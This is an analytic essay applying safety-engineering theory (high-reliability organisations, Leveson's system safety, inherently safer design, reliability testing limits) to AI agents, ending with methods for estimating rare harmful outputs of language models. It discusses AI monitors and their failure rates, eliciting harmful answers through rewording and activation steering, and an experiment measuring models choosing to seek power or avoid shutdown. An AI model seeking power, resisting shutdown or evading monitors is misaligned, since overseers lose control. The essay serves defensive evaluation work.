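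Dietterich recommends combining several different models to guard against errors in any one of them. Leveson and colleagues point out that the backups described in the high-reliability studies protect against random component failures, but that duplication does not protect against design errors. Four separate teams are unlikely to set four engines wrongly by chance, but copies of one AI policy share its flaws. Kim and colleagues found that even different models often make the same mistakes.

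### Whether vigilance explains the record

Leveson and colleagues object that the researchers chose organisations with good safety records and looked for what they had in common, when less safe organisations might do the same things. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects cases this way. She also admits that the team knew little of the organisations' histories and so may have missed practices that no longer served a purpose. She illustrates this with a story, probably apocryphal, about an artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. One soldier always stood aside with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why until a veteran explained that the position was for holding the horses, which the crew no longer had.

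Studying only successes can refute the claim that no organisation could run such a system safely for long, since one example is enough. But it cannot establish which practices kept the system safe. Weick and Sutcliffe do examine failures, including Cerro Grande. They count wildland firefighting crews among high-reliability organisations, yet explain the Cerro Grande crew's failure by its departure from high-reliability principles. If success counts as evidence of vigilance and failure as evidence of a lapse, no outcome can count against the theory.

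The good records are also narrower than the term "high-reliability organisation" suggests. Enterprise had an excellent record with its arresting gear but ran aground on a rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought that an exercise combining two usually separate ones might have been partly responsible. Roberts acknowledges that the team studied parts of organisations, such as flight operations, rather than whole ones.

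A more damaging objection is that these operations may owe their safety to their design. Leveson and colleagues argue that most of the systems the researchers studied were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it causes harm. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues themselves write that controllers "deliberately stay far away from the edge", although they insist that carriers operate close to it.

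A defender of the theory could reply that slack is useless unless somebody uses it. A five-mile gap between two aircraft on converging courses prevents a collision only if a controller notices in time. This seems right, but it implies that safety depends on both vigilance and loose coupling, so the carriers and control centres are not evidence of what vigilance would achieve without slack.

The authority to stop work also depends on design. Leveson and colleagues note that the only safety decision junior sailors can make is to abort a landing. The sea around a carrier is usually clear, so the aircraft can almost always fly round and try again, and the sailor needs no wider knowledge to abort safely. At busy airports, however, pilots who aborted a landing have come close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. An organisation that gives a monitor the power to stop an AI agent must therefore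 ensure that stopping is safe at every point in the task.

### Slow learning and competing goals

The organisations that the Berkeley group admired had taken decades to become safe. Flight Safety Australia reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are totals, not rates, so a smaller fleet may account for part of the fall. Better design also accounts for some of it. Over those decades the Navy introduced the angled flight deck, which lets an aircraft that misses the cables take off again instead of running into aircraft parked ahead.

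La Porte and Consolini (1991), whom Leveson and colleagues quote, describe organisations with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and relatively stable technology. Leveson and colleagues reply that safety is comparatively easy with full knowledge, and that most hazardous systems have to run without it. Air traffic control had changed little in thirty years, mainly because attempts to introduce new technology had failed.

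Rochlin and colleagues describe less settled conditions on carriers, whose aircraft and electronics had grown steadily more complex since the 1940s. Crews learned to use the new equipment at sea, with no manual for fitting it into their routines. But the Navy changed its methods only after a unit had demonstrated an improvement, and long-serving petty officers carried what they had learned from ship to ship. The researchers expected the Soviet navy, which was then fitting out a large nuclear carrier, to need several training cycles of two or three years each, and to lose some lives in the process unless it was remarkably lucky.

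Developers of AI agents often replace the underlying model within months. Staff who have learned the warning signs of one model may find that its successor fails in other ways. Some of their knowledge will carry over, such as which databases matter most and which actions nobody can reverse, because it concerns the systems around the model rather than the model's behaviour. An organisation that keeps its permissions and procedures stable while it changes models therefore has a better chance of learning as the carriers did.

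The organisations under study could also put safety first more easily than most. Leveson and colleagues note that air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, and that a peacetime carrier can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. A company that sells a product faces stronger pressure to compromise on safety. NASA faced such pressure too before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Whatever its managers said about safety, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the space station.

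SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that protects submarines from flooding, is the one clear case they found of an organisation that puts safety first in practice. The Navy had lost no submarine through a failure of hull integrity in the programme's 45 years. SUBSAFE covers only the hull and the systems needed to control and recover from flooding, and it rarely has to trade safety against the mission, since a flooded submarine cannot carry one out. Its success suggests that strict vigilance works best when an organisation applies it to a few well-defined disasters. For a company that uses AI agents, these might be an agent deleting the only copy of a database or transferring a large sum.

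### Reconciling the schools and testing them

Shrivastava and colleagues argue in *Normal Accident Theory versus High Reliability Theory* (2009) that the two schools seem to disagree because they look at different stages of an accident. High-reliability theory describes the period when errors are small and there is time to act, while Perrow's theory describes what happens once failures interact faster than people can respond. The Cerro Grande fire fits this idea well. At 3 a.m. on Friday, a fresh crew might have held it. By Sunday, winds of up to 50 miles an hour were driving it through the canyons, and no amount of attention could have stopped it quickly.

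The reconciliation is useful because it turns a general dispute into a question about how much time each system allows between the first visible sign of trouble and irreversible harm. But it leaves open how often vigilant people use that time well, and Shrivastava and colleagues accept that it does not make either theory testable. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that Perrow's theory is difficult to test because no accident-free record, however long, rules out a future accident. Sagan's near misses do not settle the dispute either, because they fit both theories.

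Researchers have never agreed on what makes an organisation highly reliable. Rochlin proposed criteria in 1993, which Roberts lists. Several concern the demands on an organisation rather than its accident record, for example that it cannot learn by trial and error because the first error may be the last. Researchers could use those criteria to choose organisations without first looking at their accidents, then compare the practices of the safer and less safe ones.

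Narrower claims are easier to test. During training, a navy could introduce wrong arresting-gear settings and count how many the listeners catch, and how quickly. The record of Enterprise doesn't include this count. The developer of an AI agent can run the same kind of test thousands of times by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones and measuring how many the monitor stops before they take effect.

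## The view that hazards must be removed by design

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), rejects Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable in some industries, because engineers decide how complex and tightly coupled a system will be. Leveson and colleagues contrast engineers with scientists, who have to take natural systems as they find them. Engineers can't change how nuclear fission works, but they can design the plant that controls it in many ways. They often choose complex, tightly coupled designs for greater capability or efficiency. Dulac and colleagues think that simpler, more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, which would mean that much of the danger comes from pursuing extra performance.

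### Reliability and safety

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, such as deaths. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but cannot call the valve safe without knowing what flows through it and what happens elsewhere when it opens. Leveson and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its parts.

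Reliability and safety are separate properties, and a system can have either one without the other. A chemical plant that dependably makes its product while poisoning people nearby is reliable but unsafe. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) gives the example of a radiotherapy machine, which can sometimes be unavailable but must never give a patient an overdose. A machine that breaks down every week, but always with its beam off, is unreliable but safe in this respect. The distinction also applies to people. The operators at Three Mile Island followed their training and made the accident worse, while operators elsewhere have prevented accidents by breaking rules. Benchmark success rates measure reliability, so a high rate is weak evidence that an AI agent is safe.

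Harm can occur even when every part works as specified. Investigators attributed the 1999 crash of NASA's Mars Polar Lander to brief false signals from the sensors in its landing legs. These signals were expected when the legs unfolded during the descent, but the software engineers had been told that such a signal meant the spacecraft had landed, so their program shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Each part met its specification, but the designers had not considered how the parts would interact.

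Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Designers state constraints that the system must always satisfy, for example that a high-power source is never on while its door is open. They then look for ways the system could violate those constraints, whether or not a part has failed. A controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the system's current state, and accidents often follow when that model is wrong. The lander's software registered a landing that had not happened, and the operators at Three Mile Island wrongly believed the reactor had too much water.

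### The order of preference

In *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, Leveson (2006) writes that engineers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then to make it less likely, then to control it if it occurs, and finally to limit the damage.

Chemical engineers began to study systematically how to eliminate hazards after an explosion killed 28 people at Flixborough, England, in 1974. The plant converted only a small part of its raw material on each pass and recycled the rest, so it held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, responded in 1977 with a lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak". In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz describes ways to avoid a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it. A company can use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, keep it in a less dangerous form,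 or do without the hazardous equipment or operation. For example, waterworks that control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid cannot overdose the water, because excess gas does not dissolve.

In 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, at a plant in Bhopal, India. The resulting leak killed at least 3,000 people, according to *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, from the US National Society of Professional Engineers. The company stored the chemical, an intermediate product, for convenience. If the plant had used it as soon as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*. Within a year of the disaster, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of such chemicals.

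Any safeguard can make the worst accident less likely, but storing less of a hazardous chemical also limits how bad that accident can be. *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a US National Research Council report, describes this as an advantage of inherently safer processes over added safeguards. The limit is especially valuable against rare failures because it holds regardless of a leak's cause or likelihood.

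If engineers cannot eliminate a hazard, they can often design the system so that failures leave it in a safe state. On a train with air brakes, air pressure holds the brakes off, so the brakes engage if the air line breaks. Designers of nuclear weapons make accidental detonation less likely by requiring a unique signal complex enough that a fire or an electrical fault is very unlikely to produce it.

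Engineers control a hazard by limiting its duration or severity, or by detecting it and returning the system to safety. Manufacturers used to make nitroglycerine in large batches that spent two hours in the reactor. A small continuous reactor cuts this to two minutes, so at the same rate of production it holds about one sixtieth as much explosive at any moment. Chemical plants also have gas detectors and emergency valves that can isolate a leak. If control fails, engineers can still limit the damage, for instance with wall panels that blow out to relieve the pressure of an explosion.

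Safeguards early in this order generally depend on fewer things going right during an emergency. Kletz illustrates this with fire protection. A water spray works only if someone or something turns it on and the valves open. Fire insulation doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or workers can remove it for maintenance and forget to replace it. A non-flammable material removes the possibility of fire. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly approaches to safety.

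Removing a hazard costs least before the plant is built, but companies may resist doing so even when it saves money. Kletz describes Higee, a compact rotating device that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment and greatly reduce the amount of hazardous liquid inside it. Few companies bought it. Operating managers distrusted rotating machinery, and project engineers saw little reason to risk delays for a saving that was a small percentage of a project's total cost.

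### Where monitoring belongs

Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, divides safeguards into inherent, passive, active and procedural types, usually in descending order of dependability. An automatic alarm is active because it must detect a problem and trigger a response, while a worker trained to watch a gauge and shut off a valve is procedural. Both kinds of monitor therefore usually rank below inherent and passive safeguards, although Hendershot notes that most plants need all four types.

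Leveson is less dismissive of monitoring. She and her colleagues prefer it to redundancy, along with simpler designs and interlocks, which block an action until conditions are safe. Monitoring can help with the second step in her order by checking that the designers' assumptions still hold before a hazard arises. At the third step, it detects a hazard that already exists, which is much more demanding because there must be a safe state to move to and enough time to reach it. A daily check that emergency valves are open can take an hour and still succeed, but a detector that has to stop a runaway reaction may have only seconds.

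Leveson also warns that it is hard to make a monitor independent of the system it checks. A monitor usually needs access to information the system uses, and that access can corrupt the information. Its designers may also share the system designers' mistaken assumptions. If a system cannot fail into a safe state, its hazard detectors must be extremely reliable. Engineers may then add equipment that tests the detectors by simulating the hazard, and more equipment to check that the tests continue. Each addition makes the arrangement more complex and less likely to work when needed.

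How often a monitor fails also depends on how often the system needs it. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), another National Research Council report, gives the example of a protection system that fails once in 1,000 demands. Its designers expect at most 10 demands a year, which would mean about one failure a century. If it actually faced 10 demands a day, it would fail about three or four times a year, even though the system itself is no worse. Similarly, a company cannot judge an AI monitor without knowing how often its agents attempt something harmful.

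### Evidence from the design

*Software for Dependable Systems* asks developers to make explicit claims about what a system will do, give evidence for them, and have the expertise to do both. Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, based his article on the same approach. He wants direct evidence that a product has its critical properties, whereas certifiers often accept proof that the developer followed approved procedures and ran enough tests.

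Testing alone rarely provides this evidence. A program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one, whereas a beam that supports ten tonnes will normally support nine. Jackson calculates that a developer needs about 5,000 tests without a failure to claim with 99% confidence that a program fails on fewer than one input in 1,000. If testing has already revealed 10 bugs, the developer needs closer to 20,000 further tests without a failure, because finding bugs is evidence that more remain.

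The National Research Council suggests that a railway might tolerate a signal that wrongly shows "stop" once in 10,000 hours, since this only causes delay, but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, and assuming a constant failure rate, demonstrating the first rate takes about 30,000 hours of faultless operation, or three and a half years. Demonstrating the second takes 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years for a single signal. The design can provide evidence much sooner. An engineer can tell from the mechanism of an old semaphore signal that a broken cable lets the arm move to "stop", without knowing how often cables break. Other causes of a wrong "go" need their own arguments.

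Developers should state each claim in terms of what happens in the world. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software blocked reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft on the ground, until the left and right landing gear were both compressed. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, then overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software met its specification, but the specification was based on the assumption that an aircraft is in the air unless both sides are compressed. If the developers had claimed that reverse thrust would be blocked only in flight, they would have had to defend that assumption.

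A dependability case is an argument that a system has its critical properties. Jackson says that it should leave no gaps, avoid unjustified assumptions, such as that parts fail independently, and take an outsider much less effort to check than it took to write. Developers can make this easier by ensuring that each critical property depends on only a small part of the system. If an online shop keeps billing strictly separate from product search, a fault in the search code cannot cause a wrong charge. The effort the argument requires then depends on the size of the billing code, not the whole shop's code. A company could argue in the same way about what an AI agent has permission to do, even if it cannot predict which actions the agent will take.

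Such arguments can still be wrong. Jackson recounts how Joshua Bloch, a programmer, found a fault in a standard search procedure that others had proved correct years earlier. The proof assumed that no sum would exceed the largest number the computer could represent. That assumption was reasonable when memories were small, but stopped being true as they grew.

### Hazards that nobody foresaw

Designers can deliberately remove only the hazards they know about. Early refrigerators used gases that were toxic, flammable or both. In the 1930s manufacturers eliminated those dangers by introducing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), but decades later scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Hendershot also cites car air bags, which protected most people in serious crashes but injured or killed some small passengers in minor ones.

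Removing a known hazard can also move the danger elsewhere. A plant that replaces a large storage tank with a small one may have to switch from rail to road deliveries. A truck carries about a tenth as much as a rail car, so more journeys are needed, and the National Research Council warns that these could increase the overall risk.

Advocates of system safety reply that hazards are far fewer than the ways of reaching them, and much easier to list. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that starts from the losses people want to prevent. Analysts then list hazards, which are states of the whole system, such as two aircraft being closer than the minimum separation. A brake failure or a distracted operator would be a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard. The handbook recommends listing no more than about seven to ten hazards,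 and adding others if later analysis reveals them. Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as that aircraft must keep the minimum separation.

At Three Mile Island, many of the dangerous combinations of valves in the wrong position would lead to the same hazard, a core without enough cooling water. Nobody could examine every combination, but analysts who began with that hazard would have had to ask how operators would know the water level in the core. The need for that question is easier to see in hindsight, but asking it does not require predicting which valves will fail.

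There is some evidence that the method finds problems other methods miss. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which experts from aviation authorities and NASA applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. They found real flaws that separate teams using existing methods had overlooked. The project compared both groups' results with problems from actual operation that neither group had known about. Most of the experts also believed STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's faults more reliably than current practice, but they made this judgement after the accidents. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and the experts' favourable opinions do not show how many hazards STPA misses.

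A short list of hazards also does not remove the need to find their causes. To keep aircraft apart, designers still have to work out how controllers, pilots and equipment might let two aircraft come too close. They can skip this search only when a safeguard works regardless of the cause, as keeping a smaller stock of chemicals does. A list also does not help with a hazard that nobody thought to include. An analyst in the 1930s would have listed fire and poisoning but not damage to the ozone layer, so CFCs would have been judged safe.

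A company's list of hazards for an AI agent can also quickly go out of date. The National Research Council describes hospitals that link patient and pharmacy records without realising that they have created a new system, with hazards that neither set of records had alone. A company can also create new hazards without realising it whenever it connects an agent to another service.

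## Whether the rate of a rare failure can be known before deployment

A company that knew how often its agent would do something disastrous could decide how much protection it needs. If the agent would delete a live database once in a billion tasks, a backup copy might be enough. If it would do so once in 10,000 tasks, the company would want to take away the agent's permission to delete. Engineers who studied flight software showed in the early 1990s that ordinary testing cannot establish rates as low as one in a billion. Machine learning researchers have since found ways to estimate the rates of some rare failures with far fewer tests, but each method needs something the tester may not have, such as a precise description of the failure.

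### The limit on plain testing

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a computer whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission is one in a billion. Such a computer runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, before it fails. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see a single failure. One failure is too little evidence for a confident estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

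Requiring a critical aircraft system to fail no more than once in a billion hours is less extreme than it looks. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a system that fails at that rate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft is likely to carry many critical systems.

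Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and each is a chance to fail. If a system handled only one input a day, and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 1.3 years. AI agents offer a similar advantage because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, whereas cost rarely allowed more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant flight computer. By the rule of three, a developer needs about three million tests in a row without a failure to claim that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks. If each test takes ten minutes, 10,000 copies can finish them in 50 hours.

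Someone still has to decide whether each test was free of failures. At five minutes per test, checking three million tests would take people 250,000 hours, or about 140 working years. A program can check faster, but then the developer has to trust the program. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts now concern the test environment and how results are judged. If there is a 1% chance that the judging program overlooks a whole class of failures, more tests judged by the same program cannot remove that doubt.

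### Why fixing bugs did not rescue the estimate

Reliability growth models fit a curve to a program's falling failure rate as developers fix the bugs that testing reveals. Extending the curve is meant to predict how reliable the corrected program is without testing it from scratch. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input dropped from 98% to 0.08% as the experimenters removed bugs. On the fitted curve, each bug causes failures about a quarter as often as the one before.

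At ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion requirement allows about three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. The curve reaches that level once programmers have removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve holds for failure rates eleven orders of magnitude below the lowest one measured, which nobody can check.

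Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and less worthwhile to remove. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards. Gaining that confidence is harder with a neural network, because retraining it to correct one behaviour can alter many others.

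A test record with no failures is weak evidence that an agent will run much longer without one. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer begins with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for a time t₀ without a failure, the probability of a further time t without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). Applied to tasks instead of time, the formula gives an agent with 10,000 clean tests a 50% chance of completing the next 10,000 tasks without a failure, but only about a 1% chance of completing the next million.

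An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can be more optimistic, but mostly because of that trust rather than the test results. Anyone who concludes after a thousand hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing must essentially have believed it before the test began. A developer's track record provides limited support for such a belief. If all n earlier products met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still an 8% chance that the eleventh product falls short. This also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for an AI model trained in a new way.

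Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that nobody could demonstrate ultra-high dependability for systems that rely on complex software. They said society could run such systems with limited confidence, refuse to run them, or openly accept a weaker requirement. In their 2011 article they stood by this conclusion but denied having set a universal limit, such as the one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands that other writers had attributed to them. They said the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is feasible. They also wanted engineers to favour designs that make evidence easier to collect, much as Jackson does.

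A failure rate can be low even if no one has proven that it is. Strigini (2025) describes scheduled civil air transport in a set of slides as remarkably safe, but that record comes from decades of flights after the aircraft entered service. A company cannot use this kind of evidence to decide whether to release a new agent.

### Learning from weaker agents

Most random tests put the agent in situations it handles easily. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict the probability that an agent fails from a given starting condition. This network needed examples of failure to learn from, but their simulated humanoid almost never fell once it was fully trained. They therefore used data from earlier in its training, when it fell much more often.

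To find a failure, researchers drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. Among five humanoid agents, the median search took 33 episodes, compared with about 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000. The median reduction was 3,100-fold for the humanoid agents and 198-fold for driving.

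A search like this does not reveal how often the agent fails in normal use, because the tester has picked the hardest conditions. Importance sampling corrects for the choice. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in normal use and q(x) the probability that the tester selects it. Each test t gets a weight Wₜ = p(xₜ)/q(xₜ), and Cₜ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it does not. The estimated failure rate is the average of the weighted failures:

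p̂ = (W₁C₁ + W₂C₂ + … + WₙCₙ) / n

On average, this estimate equals the true rate as long as the tester has some chance of selecting each condition that can cause a failure. The estimate varies least from one series of tests to the next when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x), so the tester should favour risky conditions but not ignore the rest.

Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks each have a 1 in 1,000 risk of failure and the rest have none. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so 10,000 random tests would produce 0.1 failures on average. A tester who draws half the tests from the risky 1% can expect five failures. Because risky tasks make up 50% of the tests but only 1% of the agent's tasks, each failure is given a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Five failures then give an estimate of 5 × 0.02/10,000, which is the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

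Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes they needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time. For the humanoid, importance sampling took 15,000 episodes and random testing took 510,000. For driving, the figures were 750 and 11,000. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails.

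The method's key assumption is that the final agent fails in similar ways to its weaker versions. The failure rates can differ. If an early humanoid is 1,000 times as likely as the final version to fall from every starting position, the predictor still ranks the positions correctly. But the method can miss a new kind of failure. Suppose one in 10,000 of the apparently safe tasks in the example always makes the agent fail, in a way that no earlier version did. The true failure rate is then about 11 in 100,000. The tester runs only 5,000 of those tasks, so there is a 61% chance that the new failure never appears and the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000. With 10,000 random tests, the chance of missing it would have been 37%.

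Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can be too low for this reason, and suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Their results also show that old failures do not always persist. When they restarted each humanoid from every position that had made it fall during training, they often found failures quickly, but for one agent they found none. The assumption may hold less well for agents built on language models, because newer versions take on new kinds of work. For example, testers cannot learn how a new model might ruin a database migration from an older model that could not carry one out.

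### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures from tests in which none occurred. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows a particular behaviour. A query with a 1 in 1,000 probability is a much stronger warning than one with a 1 in a billion probability, even if both produced harmless answers in the test.

The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability P into a score, −log(−log P), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They plot these against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer queries. The theory predicts a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

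A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷ (1 in 460) for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1 in 60) for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability that the model would answer a query with one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little computation because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts came within a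 factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest among 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was about fiftyfold. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

They also forecast the chance that at least one answer would be harmful in deployments of up to 500,000 queries. When based on 1,000 queries, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. Another experiment varied the standing instructions that a business might give a model, and measured how often the model chose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The predicted maximum probability was off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs the forecast.

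The method fails if a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. The line then describes only the safer queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found such errors in practice. It used real user prompts that a filter had marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others. The researchers had split the prompts at random, so the error arose without any change in the kind of prompt, and the second set was only about eight times as large as the first.

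Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model so that tests are more informative about it. During training, they repeatedly make a forecast from a small set of inputs, compare it with the results on a large set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They accept only adjustments that lower a task's risk, so that the model cannot become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. In a simulated grid with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14. The method has worked in small experiments, but on the toxic prompts the typical improvement was only about threefold.

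### Estimating rare outputs

Estimating how often a given query produces a harmful answer is a separate problem from finding dangerous queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton (2025) with formalising low-probability estimation for language models. Wu and Hilton worked on the second problem. They estimated how often a random prompt would make a model produce one particular token (a word or part of a word) when the model always picks its most likely output. One of their methods was importance sampling over prompts.

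In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to language models' answers. They first showed that testing only one answer per request is misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

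To avoid sampling so many answers, researchers made a less safe copy of each model they tested. They averaged the model's internal activity separately on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference, and added it to the model's activity as it wrote. This technique, called activation steering, makes harmful answers more common. Each harmful answer then gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, so an answer that is 50 times as likely from the copy counts for one fiftieth. Using this method, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. In general, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates.

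The researchers then measured how sensitive a model is to wording by having another model reword the requests without making them adversarial. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, the model Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 5 in a trillion, but for the most dangerous of 25 rewordings it was about 1 in 670. The first figure is far too small to check by sampling 10,000 answers, but wording had a large effect across the models. A low estimate for one query is therefore weak evidence that the probability is also low for similar queries.

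These experiments used single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying. An agent's run can contain hundreds of actions, and its importance weight is the product of the ratios for every step. If the unsafe copy is twice as likely as the original to take each of 100 steps, the run's weight is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Runs that differ only moderately can therefore have very different weights, and a few of them may determine the whole estimate.

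*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that doesn't need an unsafe copy. It samples only from the original model but periodically shifts effort to partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Suppose a failure requires two successive steps, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling would need about a million runs to see it once. A tester who could recognise the runs that had completed the first step, and continue each of them in many ways, would need only a few thousand.

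This works only if the tester can tell which partial runs are more likely to end in failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which targets models that act as agents, notes that the ideal score would be the probability that a run will fail. But before the run starts, that score is the failure rate the tester wants to find. Learning an approximate score from examples is also hard, because a failure with probability μ appears only about once in 1/μ ordinary runs. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by using weaker agents, and Angell and colleagues by using a deliberately unsafe copy. In both cases, the tester has to assume that the substitute fails in the same ways as the original.

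### A test with known answers

Researchers can check that assumption if they have a large collection of the original model's real failures. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built one for *PosteriorBench* by sampling 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They labelled all one billion answers for seven easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character. From these they made 21 tasks, in which the behaviour's probability ranges from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000.

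Each task requires a sampler, a modified model or procedure that produces the rare behaviour often but in the same way the original model would. Xun and colleagues score two kinds of error, missing some forms of the behaviour and producing forms that the original model almost never would. Either error can make an estimate of the behaviour's true probability less accurate, and samplers with better scores gave more accurate estimates.

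No method reproduced the original model's behaviour faithfully with few model runs. Prompting the model to show the behaviour and steering its activations required few runs, but both methods stopped improving after about 100,000, when their answers were still very different from the original's. On one task, the steered model produced strings of broken words around a swear word, whereas the original's rare profanities came in ordinary sentences. Fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behaviour was more faithful, but caught up with the other two methods only after about a million runs. Using many runs is hard to avoid, since it takes about ten million answers to collect 100 examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers. None of the more elaborate training methods clearly improved on plain fine-tuning.

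These results limit how far one can generalise from Angell and colleagues' success. Their method worked well for harmful compliance, sycophancy and invented facts, for which earlier researchers had developed steering techniques. In PosteriorBench, steering failed on some behaviours but not others, depending more on the behaviour than on its rarity. A tester who steers a model towards an unfamiliar failure has no easy way to tell whether the steered model fails in the same way as the original would.

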